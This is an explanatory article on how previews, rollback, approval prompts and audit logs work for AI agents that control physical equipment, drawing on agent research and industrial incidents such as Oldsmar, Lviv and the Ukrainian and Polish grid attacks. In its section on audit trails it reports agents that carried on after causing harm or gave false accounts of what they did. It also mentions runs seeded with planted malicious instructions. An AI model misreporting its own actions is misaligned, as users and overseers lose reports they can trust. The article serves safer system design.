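# Software safeguards for AI agents when their actions have physical consequences

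## How AI agents reach physical equipment, and the four software safeguards

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often many in a row. The most familiar agents write code and edit files, and the people who build and use them rely on four main safeguards. A preview shows what an action will change. Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state. An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent. An audit trail records who or what took each action, when, and on what inputs. Engineers have begun to connect the same kind of agent to machines and building equipment, where an action can open a valve, heat a room or use up a material. It is much less clear what the four safeguards achieve there.

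### From a tool call to a valve

A language model on its own only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model acts through tools. The model receives a list of available tools and outputs a structured request, the tool call, which names one tool and the values to pass to it. A separate program, the harness, executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then makes the next call. A session can run through hundreds of these rounds. The process is the same whether the tool operates a text editor or a piece of industrial equipment.

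Computer-controlled industrial equipment is part of operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction, which an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out. In a factory, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. Operators monitor and command many controllers at once, often remotely, through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software.

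Suppose an agent is asked to cool a room. It reads the temperature and makes a tool call to change the room's setpoint from 20 °C to 18 °C. The harness runs the call and sends the new setpoint to the supervisory software, which sends it over the plant's network to the controller. The room is warmer than the new setpoint, so the controller opens a chilled-water valve further. More cold water runs through a coil, the air cools, and some time later a sensor registers the drop. The reading passes back through the controller and the supervisory software, and the agent receives it as the result of another tool call.

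The agent in this example changes only the controller's setpoint, or target, and the controller keeps moving the valve to meet it after the agent's session has ended. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such control loops. Sometimes the loops are nested, with the measurement in one determining the setpoint of another, so changing one setpoint can move several pieces of equipment.

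Two open standards make the connection fairly easy to build. OPC UA lets other programs find and use a machine's variables and functions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives language models a uniform way to call outside programs, and these can include a machine's OPC UA functions, as *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains.

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, tested a short version of the chain, with no supervisory software between the model and the controller. They gave five language models tools to read a variable on a Siemens PLC, overwrite it, or adjust it by an amount or a percentage. The models executed between 90 and 98 per cent of 50 typed commands correctly. Asked to reduce a motor speed by 10, GPT-5 raised it by 10 because it left out the minus sign. Another model, asked to increase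 the speed by 20, made the change twice and so added 40. The faulty calls were valid commands, and the controller's variables changed accordingly. Newer models may well make such errors less often. The team later moved the system to a working spray-coating machine, where the model could also read each parameter's permitted range and the PLC's failure messages.

### The levels of an industrial system

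Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort equipment and software into levels, from level 0, the devices that touch the physical process, to levels 4 and 5, the company's business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sets out established and potential uses of AI at each level.

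| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to identify significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
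| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing software and historians (stores of past process data) | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT systems | Agents and language models for business processes; analysis of plant and IT data, including threat detection |

The agencies place predictive machine learning mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, some distance from the equipment, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The cooling command above goes in the opposite direction, down to a controller at level 1, and by 2026 several groups had built systems that send such commands.

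### Where agents are in use in late 2026

Most industrial agents still only monitor equipment and notify operators, according to *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), which was written by engineers at a firm that builds control systems. In the paper's example, an agent finds that a machine's failures track the number of operating cycles rather than the time elapsed. The agent recommends a different maintenance schedule, and an operator decides whether to adopt it.

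Vendors already sell industrial AI agents, but the available figures do not show how many plants use them. IoT Analytics' *Mid-2026 industrial AI pulse check* (2026) counted 29 such products at the 2026 Hannover trade fair, 72 per cent of them on the market. Its analysts judge agents strongest in recommendations, exception handling and supervised execution. In Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, 40 per cent of participants reported using generative and agentic AI, but that category also includes ordinary chatbots. Eighteen per cent reported physical AI or closed-loop systems, in which the control acts on its own measurements without a person approving each action, but the figure does not show how many of those systems contain a language model.

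Some AI systems act on equipment directly. At Hannover, the automation company Beckhoff demonstrated software that turns an engineer's typed command into machine motion. Dell showed a system from a Colorado brewery in which a language model receives live data from a centrifuge and triggers small changes through SCADA. A Dell representative told IoT Analytics that a customer might let the software move a parameter by 10 per cent and require a person for anything larger.

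A research plant in South Korea offers a better documented case. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-handling system of the kind used to keep industrial rooms dry. The agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. Every command passed through one piece of software that checked it against fixed limits, wrote the value, read it back and recorded it. The software rejected 25 of the 61 commands it received. This count should be interpreted with care because the researchers told the agents the goal but not which one setpoint they could change in each run or what its limits were. The agents could learn these only from rejected commands.

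### What the four safeguards assume

When an agent edits a configuration file on a programmer's computer, the usual preview is a diff, which shows the lines that will be removed next to the lines that will replace them. This preview works only if software can compute the effect of the action beforehand. For a direct edit, it can do so exactly, because the effect is the new text.

Reviewing commands before they run is less reliable once the agent runs other programs. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine command to build a project, in which a malicious component reads the user's private key and alters the computer's settings, while the user sees only an innocuous command. Their remedy is a file system that lets the command run but keeps its changes to files in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user can then review the actual changes while the original files remain intact. This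 works because a computer can hold two versions of a file at once.

For rollback, the agent's software saves a copy of the file, or of the whole project, before the edit. This assumes that the old state is stored somewhere and that restoring it repairs the harm. Either assumption can fail. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent were wholly or partly unrecoverable, and recovery in another 29 per cent took the user substantial effort. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a nuisance, so these shares are a poor guide to how often agents lose data in general. They do show that files, the easiest case for rollback, are often not safe in practice. Some of the losses involved work that nobody had saved. Restoring files also cannot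 undo the leak of a password that someone has already read.

An approval gate appears to the user as a consent prompt. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to decide when to show it. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action labelled "always", such as uploading a file, and lets the agent proceed with those labelled "never", such as scrolling a page. For actions labelled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether the particular action needs consent.

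Approval depends on the person having enough time and information to judge the request. Frequent prompts make careful judgment less likely, and Zhong and colleagues describe users who approve everything blindly or switch the prompts off. With the build command, even an attentive user would lack the information to judge the request.

The audit trail of a file edit is a log of tool calls and their results. For AI in industrial settings, CISA and its partners describe it as a record of all the system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. The safeguard depends on the log capturing what happened. An agent's own account is a poor substitute. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of harm, and in those that showed the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in another 11 per cent. A log can also include every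 command but omit the effects, for example by recording a build command but not the files it touched.

### A file and a pump

An agent can go from working on files to operating equipment within a single job. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents an assistant for PLC programmers with four levels of access: advice in text, code on request, compilation, and deployment to the PLC after the engineer explicitly confirms it. The first three levels involve text and code, and the safeguards apply much as they would on any programmer's computer. At the fourth level, the code runs physical equipment, which in the demonstration plant is a machine that pushes metal discs onto a conveyor belt.

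An agent might change a pump's setpoint to raise the chlorine dose in drinking water from 1 to 2 milligrams per litre. In software, this is nearly the same as the file edit, since in both a tool call replaces one stored value with another. A difference listing would show both values correctly and help an operator catch a slip such as 20 for 2, but it would not show the effect on the water. How much chlorine reaches the first house depends on the flow, what else is in the water and the condition of the pump, so predicting it requires a model of the plant.

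Writing the old value back takes a moment. By then the pump has treated some water at the higher dose, and that water is already in the pipes.

Approval also works differently than it does for a file, because the water keeps flowing while a prompt is pending. An operator who replies after twenty minutes is approving a change based on readings that are twenty minutes old, and if the water did need more chlorine, it went without enough during the wait. The log will contain the value the agent wrote and perhaps the value the software read back from the controller, but neither is evidence that the pump delivered the dose. To check that, the operator needs a chlorine sensor further down the line that they have some reason to trust.

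Physical systems can also respond slowly. In the plant that Joo and Kim used, the temperature of the test chamber responds to a change in the supply-air setpoint with a time constant of about three hours, which is how long it takes to complete a little under two thirds of its eventual change. Someone who checks after ten minutes will see the new setpoint but almost no change in the chamber's temperature.

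## Which actions can be undone, and what undoing means

Database engineers were asking which actions a computer can undo long before AI agents existed. They group changes into transactions, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. A bank transfer is the usual example, since a debit without the matching credit would lose money. If a transaction fails partway through, the database has to undo the changes already made, and it can do that only for some kinds of change.

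### Real actions

In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the database researcher Jim Gray sorted actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions are ordinary changes to a database, which the system must be able to undo if the transaction fails, so it logs the old and new values for each change. Real actions cannot be undone. Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings.

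Gray illustrates the difference between actions that can and cannot be undone with the story of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let him undo his journey, but not the killing of the Minotaur.

Because the system cannot undo a real action, Gray's rule is to delay it until the transaction commits, when the transaction's changes become final. Until then, the system only keeps a list of the real actions to be taken. If the transaction fails, the system discards the list without having taken any of them. If the transaction commits, the system works through the list, whose entries are numbered so that a crash partway through does not lead to the same action twice. A cash machine that follows this rule settles the account before it dispenses the cash.

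Leaving the physical action until last suits a cash machine because the transaction can finish without confirmation that the banknotes were dispensed. This order doesn't work for a lot of other physical tasks. For example, an agent that opens a valve to find out how quickly a tank fills needs the result before it can choose its next step. Gray saw a related difficulty in a rival design of the time, which kept every past version of a record instead of overwriting it. He thought it unclear how such a system could treat commands to real devices, such as the rods of a nuclear reactor, as versions.

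### Compensation and sagas

Gray's only remedy for a committed transaction is compensation, which means running another transaction that offsets it. If a payroll system underpays someone, it makes a second payment for the difference. Bruce Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), applied compensation to real actions as well. If the action was to fire a missile, he wrote, the compensation could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". The debit corrects the stock record and the apology is for the people affected, but neither undoes the damage the missile caused.

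Garcia-Molina and Salem made compensation a general method in *SAGAS* (1987). Their immediate concern was speed, because a long transaction holds on to the data it uses and makes shorter ones wait. They proposed breaking the long transaction into a sequence of small ones, a saga, in which each step commits on its own. The database guarantees that either every step completes or it runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done. If someone has booked a flight and a car for a trip but no hotel has a room, the system cancels the car and the flight. Gray had also used a travel agent as his example, and suggested that if all else failed, the compensating transaction might send a person a message asking for help.

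Compensation often doesn't fully restore the original state. The website Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that reversing a mistaken bank transfer corrects the balance but leaves two transfers on the statement. It also describes a company that mails a letter in error, then phones the customer to ask them to ignore it. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that a cancelled flight may not bring a full refund and that the compensating step can itself fail, sometimes requiring a person to intervene. It advises designers to identify the points of no return and put irreversible steps after all the critical checks. This resembles Gray's rule for real actions, applied to a longer sequence of work.

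### Restoring an agent after it has acted

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that a user can return the agent to an earlier point and try again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's conversation and working state but doesn't reverse a payment it has made. The restored agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. Banks normally catch repeated payments by their reference number, but a language model writes a new request with a new number, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 runs that included a restore and in none of 10 runs without one. None of the 12 frameworks the team surveyed guarantees that an external action happens exactly once.

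Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate log of irreversible tool calls that survives the restore. If the agent repeats a logged call, the software returns the recorded result without running the call again. If the new call differs in substance, the software blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. They tested the failure but not this remedy, which depends on a second language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing.

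With physical equipment, the harm from a repeated call depends on whether the command sets a value or adds to one. Writing a setpoint of 18 °C twice leaves it at 18 °C, but an agent that twice tells a pump to add 50 millilitres adds 100. Similarly, a model in Hofmann and colleagues' tests raised a speed by 20 twice.

Newer recovery systems for agents often use the two older ideas. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems from 2026. One of them, Cordon, holds outward effects in an outbox until it has checked them together, which resembles Gray's deferral. Another, Planarian, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions on rollback, as a saga would. None of the systems removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached an outside service, such as a sent message.

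Rollback can also fail for reasons unrelated to outside effects. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess what would have prevented failure in 95 failed agent runs, most of them attempts to answer research questions. By this assessment, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

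Researchers have paid fairly little attention to recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. More of this research concerns storing and retrieving information than recovering from its misuse, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". They also argue that an agent's outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. Anyone arranging compensation would need that link to know which commitments a bad record had led to.

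### Searching for a way back before acting

An agent's software can also look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for small language models. Someone who knows the tools first writes a catalogue of how to reverse each one. Before any call that would change something, POLAR uses the catalogue and the current state of the database to search for a sequence of calls that would reverse the effect.

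Each step in the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the catalogue author's confidence in the entry.
- An action that is reversible only under a stated condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* stands for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses up a resource for good, or that has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

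The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR rejects the call if that score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a compensating step with a loss of 0.1 would score 0.855 and pass. With a loss of 0.2, it would score 0.76, and POLAR would reject the call.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models did better on the airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse. Most models did worse or no better in the shop. A likely reason is that POLAR blocked returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, although customers may legitimately ask for them. Outside effects accounted for 48 per cent of its 1,745 refusals.

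It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. In a separate set of airline runs, a version that refused nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. POLAR also does not test the recovery sequences it finds, so they may not work.

### The reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

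| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time |
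| R4: irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

Exact restoration (R1) has three requirements. A version history or a copy made beforehand must fully record the earlier state. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first requirement but not the other two.

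Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 of the tools in R0, mostly because these only read information. They put 115 of the other 203 in R4 and only 31 in R1. They wrote these draft labels with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31 in R1, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only one of the 31 stayed in R1. The exact counts are therefore unsettled, but under either set of ratings, few tools that change something allow exact restoration.

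Records of 2,158 runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were replayed to estimate how often the classes would interrupt a user. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule, asking before any action that writes data, would have asked 1,895 times, so the classes did not reduce the number of prompts compared with that rule. Saving a copy of a file before changing it, so that the software could treat the change as restorable, removed one prompt.

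The classes did better on runs with planted malicious instructions. In 29 of these runs, the harm could be linked to a particular action. Software using the classes would have stopped all 29 actions for approval, while the simpler rule would have stopped 18. The difference comes entirely from treating web page fetches as possible data leaks.

The most useful experiments on rollback test what happens to work that someone does after the agent has acted. In one, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit erased the person's work every time. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. If the agent and the person had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged.

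In a less obvious case, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state, but it also deleted the new row. A test that compared only the before and after states would have passed. Gray wrote in 1981 that undoing one transaction should not undo another's later update. His partial solution was to log the amount added or subtracted instead of the old and new values, so that the system can remove a mistaken deposit of 50 without affecting later deposits.

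Some undo commands restored less than expected. The documented undo for one routine command in Git, a version-control program, brought back the files but not the record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong in some cases.

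Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this evidence is limited. Only one reviewer, Waghmare or Sufi, checked the labels. They chose the test cases deliberately, used made-up files and never had two people writing at once. They did not measure whether the classes prevent harm in real use. The classes also describe only calls that succeed as requested. They leave out malfunctioning tools, which in physical equipment would include a valve that sticks half open.

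### Four physical actions

The experiments covered files, code, databases and browsers, but the three requirements for exact restoration are general enough to try on physical actions. The results vary considerably by action.

Switching off a lamp is most like a file edit. The agent can record that the lamp was on and switch it back on without help. The action meets all three requirements if the room was empty in the meantime, but it fails the third if the lamp lit a staircase and someone was on the stairs, because that person has acted on the changed state.

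Suppose instead that the agent drains a tank. A level gauge records how full the tank was but not what was in it or how warm it was, so the record of its earlier state is incomplete. Closing the drain valve restores only the valve. Whether the agent can recover the liquid depends on the pipework, even though the drain command is the same. If the liquid ran into a holding vessel with a pump and a return line, the agent can probably put most of it back. If it ran into a sewer, the agent can at best compensate by refilling the tank with new liquid, which costs money, and the old liquid becomes a problem for whoever treats the sewage.

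The agent can cool an overheated batch back to exactly its recorded earlier temperature, but the heat may have changed the material, as it does an egg. A thermometer does not measure that change, so the batch can look fully restored when it is not. The agent also has no command that would reverse the change. The third requirement can hold even though the batch is ruined, because no outsider has to be involved. Making a new batch would compensate for the loss if more ingredients were available, but for a one-off sample there may be no compensation.

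An agent that cuts a metal part too deeply cannot undo the cut, because the cutting machine can only remove metal. This is true even if the agent has a nearly perfect record of the part, with a drawing and a scan from before the cut, has complete authority over the machine, and nobody outside the workshop knows what happened. In software, the second requirement, authority, is usually enough, since an agent with permission to write a file can write its old contents. An agent controlling a machine tool also needs a physical way to restore the earlier state.

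The published classes fit these actions only roughly. Waghmare and Sufi list changes to physical state under R3, so by default an agent would have to ask before taking any of the four. That is strict for a lamp in an empty room, which fits R1, and for a cheap part that the workshop can replace at a known cost, which fits R2. R3 is too lenient for the one-off sample, but the most serious effect decides the class, which would put that action in R4. An operator can also lower a class by recording a reason. The software checks that this declaration is in order but cannot check that it is true, and Waghmare and Sufi did not test any such exception on equipment.

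Timing is another gap. A tool's entry can include an undo window, which would suit a batch that can survive two minutes of overheating. But someone would have to work out that window from the process, and it could change from one batch to the next.

POLAR's categories fit some physical actions fairly well. Its zero score for using up a resource would apply to a consumed sample, and its compensating steps would apply to a tank that the agent can refill at a cost. But Kang and colleagues wrote catalogues only for their three customer-service settings. POLAR also reads the current state from a database, and in those simulations a booking existed only as a database entry. A plant's database holds sensor readings, which may be wrong or omit what matters, as with the egg.

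### Reversible actions that do serious harm

How easily someone can reverse an action is separate from how much harm it does. Waghmare and Sufi note that an action someone can later compensate for may hurt people first, so they do not offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity. Kang and colleagues likewise say that their score measures recoverability and not safety.

The replayed runs give some idea of how far the two can differ. A rule that required approval only before high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 prompts in the harmless runs, far fewer than the classes did, but it would have stopped only 9 of the 29 harmful actions in the other runs.

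With physical equipment, the gap between being reversible and being harmless can be wider, because harm can build up for as long as the changed state lasts. Cutting up scrap metal is irreversible but hardly matters. Switching off the extractor fan in a workshop full of solvent fumes is easy to reverse, but an hour without the fan could poison someone. If an operator moved the fan to R1 because it is easy to switch back on, the suggested policy would let the agent turn it off and notify someone afterwards, and the fumes would build up until somebody read the message.

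## Rollback: restoring a setting does not restore the process

If an agent has written a bad setpoint to a controller, writing the old value back restores the setting, which is the value or program stored in the equipment. It may not restore the device that stores and acts on the setting, such as the controller, or the network hardware that links that device to its operators. It also may not restore the process, meaning the water, heat or electricity that the equipment handles and the service people get from it.

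The distinction hardly matters for a text file, because the file is what the user cares about and saving the wrong text in it does not break the computer.

A physical process, such as the chlorine dosing described earlier, can stay changed after the setting and the device are back to normal. A building that has lost its heating needs more fuel to warm up again. Equipment may have overheated or run dry while the wrong setting was active. People may have drunk over-chlorinated water or spent a night in the cold, which violates Waghmare and Sufi's requirement that nobody outside has acted on the changed state.

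Officials and investigators have described several incidents in enough detail to compare what recovered and when. They blamed none of these incidents on an AI agent, but once a command reaches the equipment, its physical effects do not depend on who sent it.

### A dangerous dose, reset within minutes

The water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, supplies about 15,000 customers and controls the water's acidity with sodium hydroxide (lye), which causes burns and can kill at high concentrations. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), an operator was at the control screen on 5 February 2021 when the cursor moved and raised the sodium hydroxide setpoint from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator had also seen the cursor move that morning but thought little of it because supervisors often logged in remotely.

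CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) reports that staff immediately restored the old value, before the supervisory software had raised an alarm, and that treatment continued as normal.

Restoring the setting was enough here because the equipment still worked and the process had hardly begun to change. Idaho National Laboratory puts the whole period of remote access at three to five minutes, while officials said the chemical would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking supply. Even with five minutes of access and a 24-hour delay, staff had almost 300 times as long as they needed. The delay is an estimate, and the reset came too soon to test it. *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (ASCE, 2021) reports that the city manager, Al Braithwaite, said the extra lye would have set off acidity alarms if the operator had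 missed the change.

It is now doubtful that there was any intruder. In 2023 Braithwaite, by then the former city manager, called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes, and an employee's mistake, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* quotes an FBI statement that the bureau had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that the case was still open. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had suggested early on that the cause might be a typing error. Someone who meant to change 100 to 111 could have typed the new digits without deleting the two old zeros, which gives 11,100.

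The wrong value was in place for only minutes on either account, so the dispute matters much more to the incident's reputation as a cyberattack than to rollback. If the cause was a typing error, Oldsmar also more closely resembles the mistakes an agent might make, such as the missing minus sign in Hofmann and colleagues' tests.

If nobody had noticed for ten hours, writing 100 back would have stopped the pump from adding too much lye, but the water it had already treated would still have been on its way to the town. On the 24-hour estimate, staff would have had 14 hours to hold that water back and then neutralise or discard it. This compensation would have used chemicals and water, and might have interrupted supply. After 30 hours, on the same estimate, the first customers would already have received the water.

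### Heating that took about a day to return

In the early hours of 23 January 2024, heating and hot water failed in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people in Lviv, Ukraine, according to LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024). *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) traces the failure to attackers who made the heating controllers report false measurements. The system then ran incorrectly, and the utility could no longer monitor the controllers remotely. The attackers did not try to destroy the controllers.

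The controllers could therefore go back into service, but restoring the heat still took many hours. Lviv City Council said the failure happened at 02:00 and stopped 324 heating points, the local units that supply the buildings. Staff had 175 of them running again by 09:30, according to UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* (2024). The mayor then announced that heating was back but only 30 per cent of the hot water was, Kraevskaya reported in *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*. Apparently by the next morning, every house in Sykhiv had heating and 98 per cent had hot water, according to council figures in UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored*.

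Accounts of the scale differ. Graham and colleagues, who work for the industrial security company Dragos, wrote that the facility supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that fixing the problem took almost two days. Ukraine's security service referred to "more than 600 households" and said the consequences were "quickly neutralized", according to The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* (2024). Six hundred households would be fewer than two for each heating point that stopped, so the figure more likely refers to buildings. Not all of those buildings necessarily lost heating, because Graham and colleagues give the number the facility supplied. Their two days may run from the start of the attack, late on 22 January, to the return of the last hot water on the 24th. Heating alone seems to have returned within about a day.

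The utility did restore the process in the sense that hot water was flowing through the same radiators again, but residents had already gone without heating in sub-zero temperatures. When people depend on a process from hour to hour, rollback can stop further harm but not undo the harm already done.

### Devices that nobody could repair

After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in December 2015, electricity was restored long before the affected devices were. Attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three regional power companies, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity. The companies sent engineers to operate the substations by hand and restored power within six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). At one company, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis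 of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rated the effect on the national power system as low because the outage was short and affected few of the country's consumers.

The attackers had also corrupted the built-in software of the converters that let control rooms communicate with substation equipment. Neither field staff nor the manufacturer could recover the converters, so the companies had to replace them (ICS-CERT, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, 2016). More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, based its account mainly on interviews with staff at the affected organisations and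 could not independently review the technical evidence.

A backup of the converters' settings would not have helped, because there was no working device to load it into. The power came back anyway, because a person at the substation can close a breaker without the converter. ICS-CERT credited the quick recovery to the companies' experience with manual operation and warned that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation.

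On 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snow, attackers disabled equipment at the grid connections of at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams. Some controllers restarted repeatedly without becoming usable, and others lost all their files. In two cases, relays that detect and isolate electrical faults shut down and would not restart. The farms kept generating electricity, so the process never stopped at most of the affected sites. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped.

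The regional grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. While that lasted, each farm kept running on its existing settings. Without the device, operators had lost their usual way to correct a setting, so they could not tell a farm to produce less power. CERT Polska gives no repair time for the farms. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, attackers can permanently damage equipment that does not verify its built-in software, so some equipment may have had to be replaced.

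### A backup that worked, and its limits

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) described a further attack on the same day, which stopped a steam turbine and the process-water treatment system at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. Customers did not lose heat or electricity, but the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026), published earlier in the year, was too favourable in reporting "no blackout or other negative consequences".

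This case is the best evidence for rollback. The attack on the control systems came at about 7:00. Staff found several controllers stopped and locked with a password they did not have. At about 7:30 they began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. CERT Polska found that this shortened the outage. It describes the outage as short-term but does not give its length. Without the backups, engineers would have had to find or rewrite the control programs before restarting the turbine.

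The recovery also shows that a factory reset may not return a plant to a state it can run from. After the reset, the controllers could accept a program, but they were of no use until staff had loaded one. The reset also erased the logs stored on the controllers, and the manufacturer, Siemens, confirmed that nobody could recover them. The attackers had also used factory resets, along with other changes, to make ten network devices at the plant unreachable.

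Another controller at the plant, which the attackers had used to get in, did not recover. Staff tried a factory reset on it too, but the reset did not repair the damaged part of its storage, and the controller would not start.

Staff also began restoring the controllers before they knew what had stopped them. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant at first blamed the stoppage on a mistake by the contractors' engineers. The attacker stayed active in the network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the recovery began, and might have stopped the controllers again. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in software agents, where restoring the agent's state often left in place the faulty plan that had caused the failure.

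### The delay before an effect and the time to reverse it

The main reason the reset succeeded at Oldsmar and came too late in Lviv is a matter of timing. An undo prevents a physical effect only if people can notice the command and reverse it before the effect arrives:

time to notice + time to reverse < delay between command and effect

The time to reverse includes the time the correction takes to reach the process. If the left side is larger, the undo can still limit the harm, but some of it will already have happened.

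| Incident | Delay before the effect | Time to notice and reverse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldsmar, 2021 | 24 to 36 hours to reach the drinking supply, by officials' estimate | Minutes | Supply unaffected |
| Lviv, 2024 | A few hours at most | 7.5 hours for 175 of 324 heating points; about a day for heating in all houses | Heating and hot water lost in freezing weather |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Almost none, since an open breaker cuts the power | Up to 6 hours | About 225,000 customers without power |
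| Poland, smaller heat and power plant, 2025 | Short for the turbine; longer for customers | Recovery began after about half an hour | Turbine stopped; customers unaffected |

Noticing a problem quickly helps only if someone can act on it. Some of the Ukrainian operators watched the breakers open on their screens, but the attackers had locked their keyboards and mice, and reversing the changes took hours. At Oldsmar, the operator who noticed the change could still use the mouse to reverse it.

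The delay also depends on which effect one wants to prevent. At Oldsmar, the water next to the pump would have changed well before the water in people's taps. At the Polish plant, half an hour was too long to keep the turbine running but short enough to protect the residents' heating. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme allows an undo window for an agent, but such a window is therefore meaningless until somebody names the effect it is meant to prevent.

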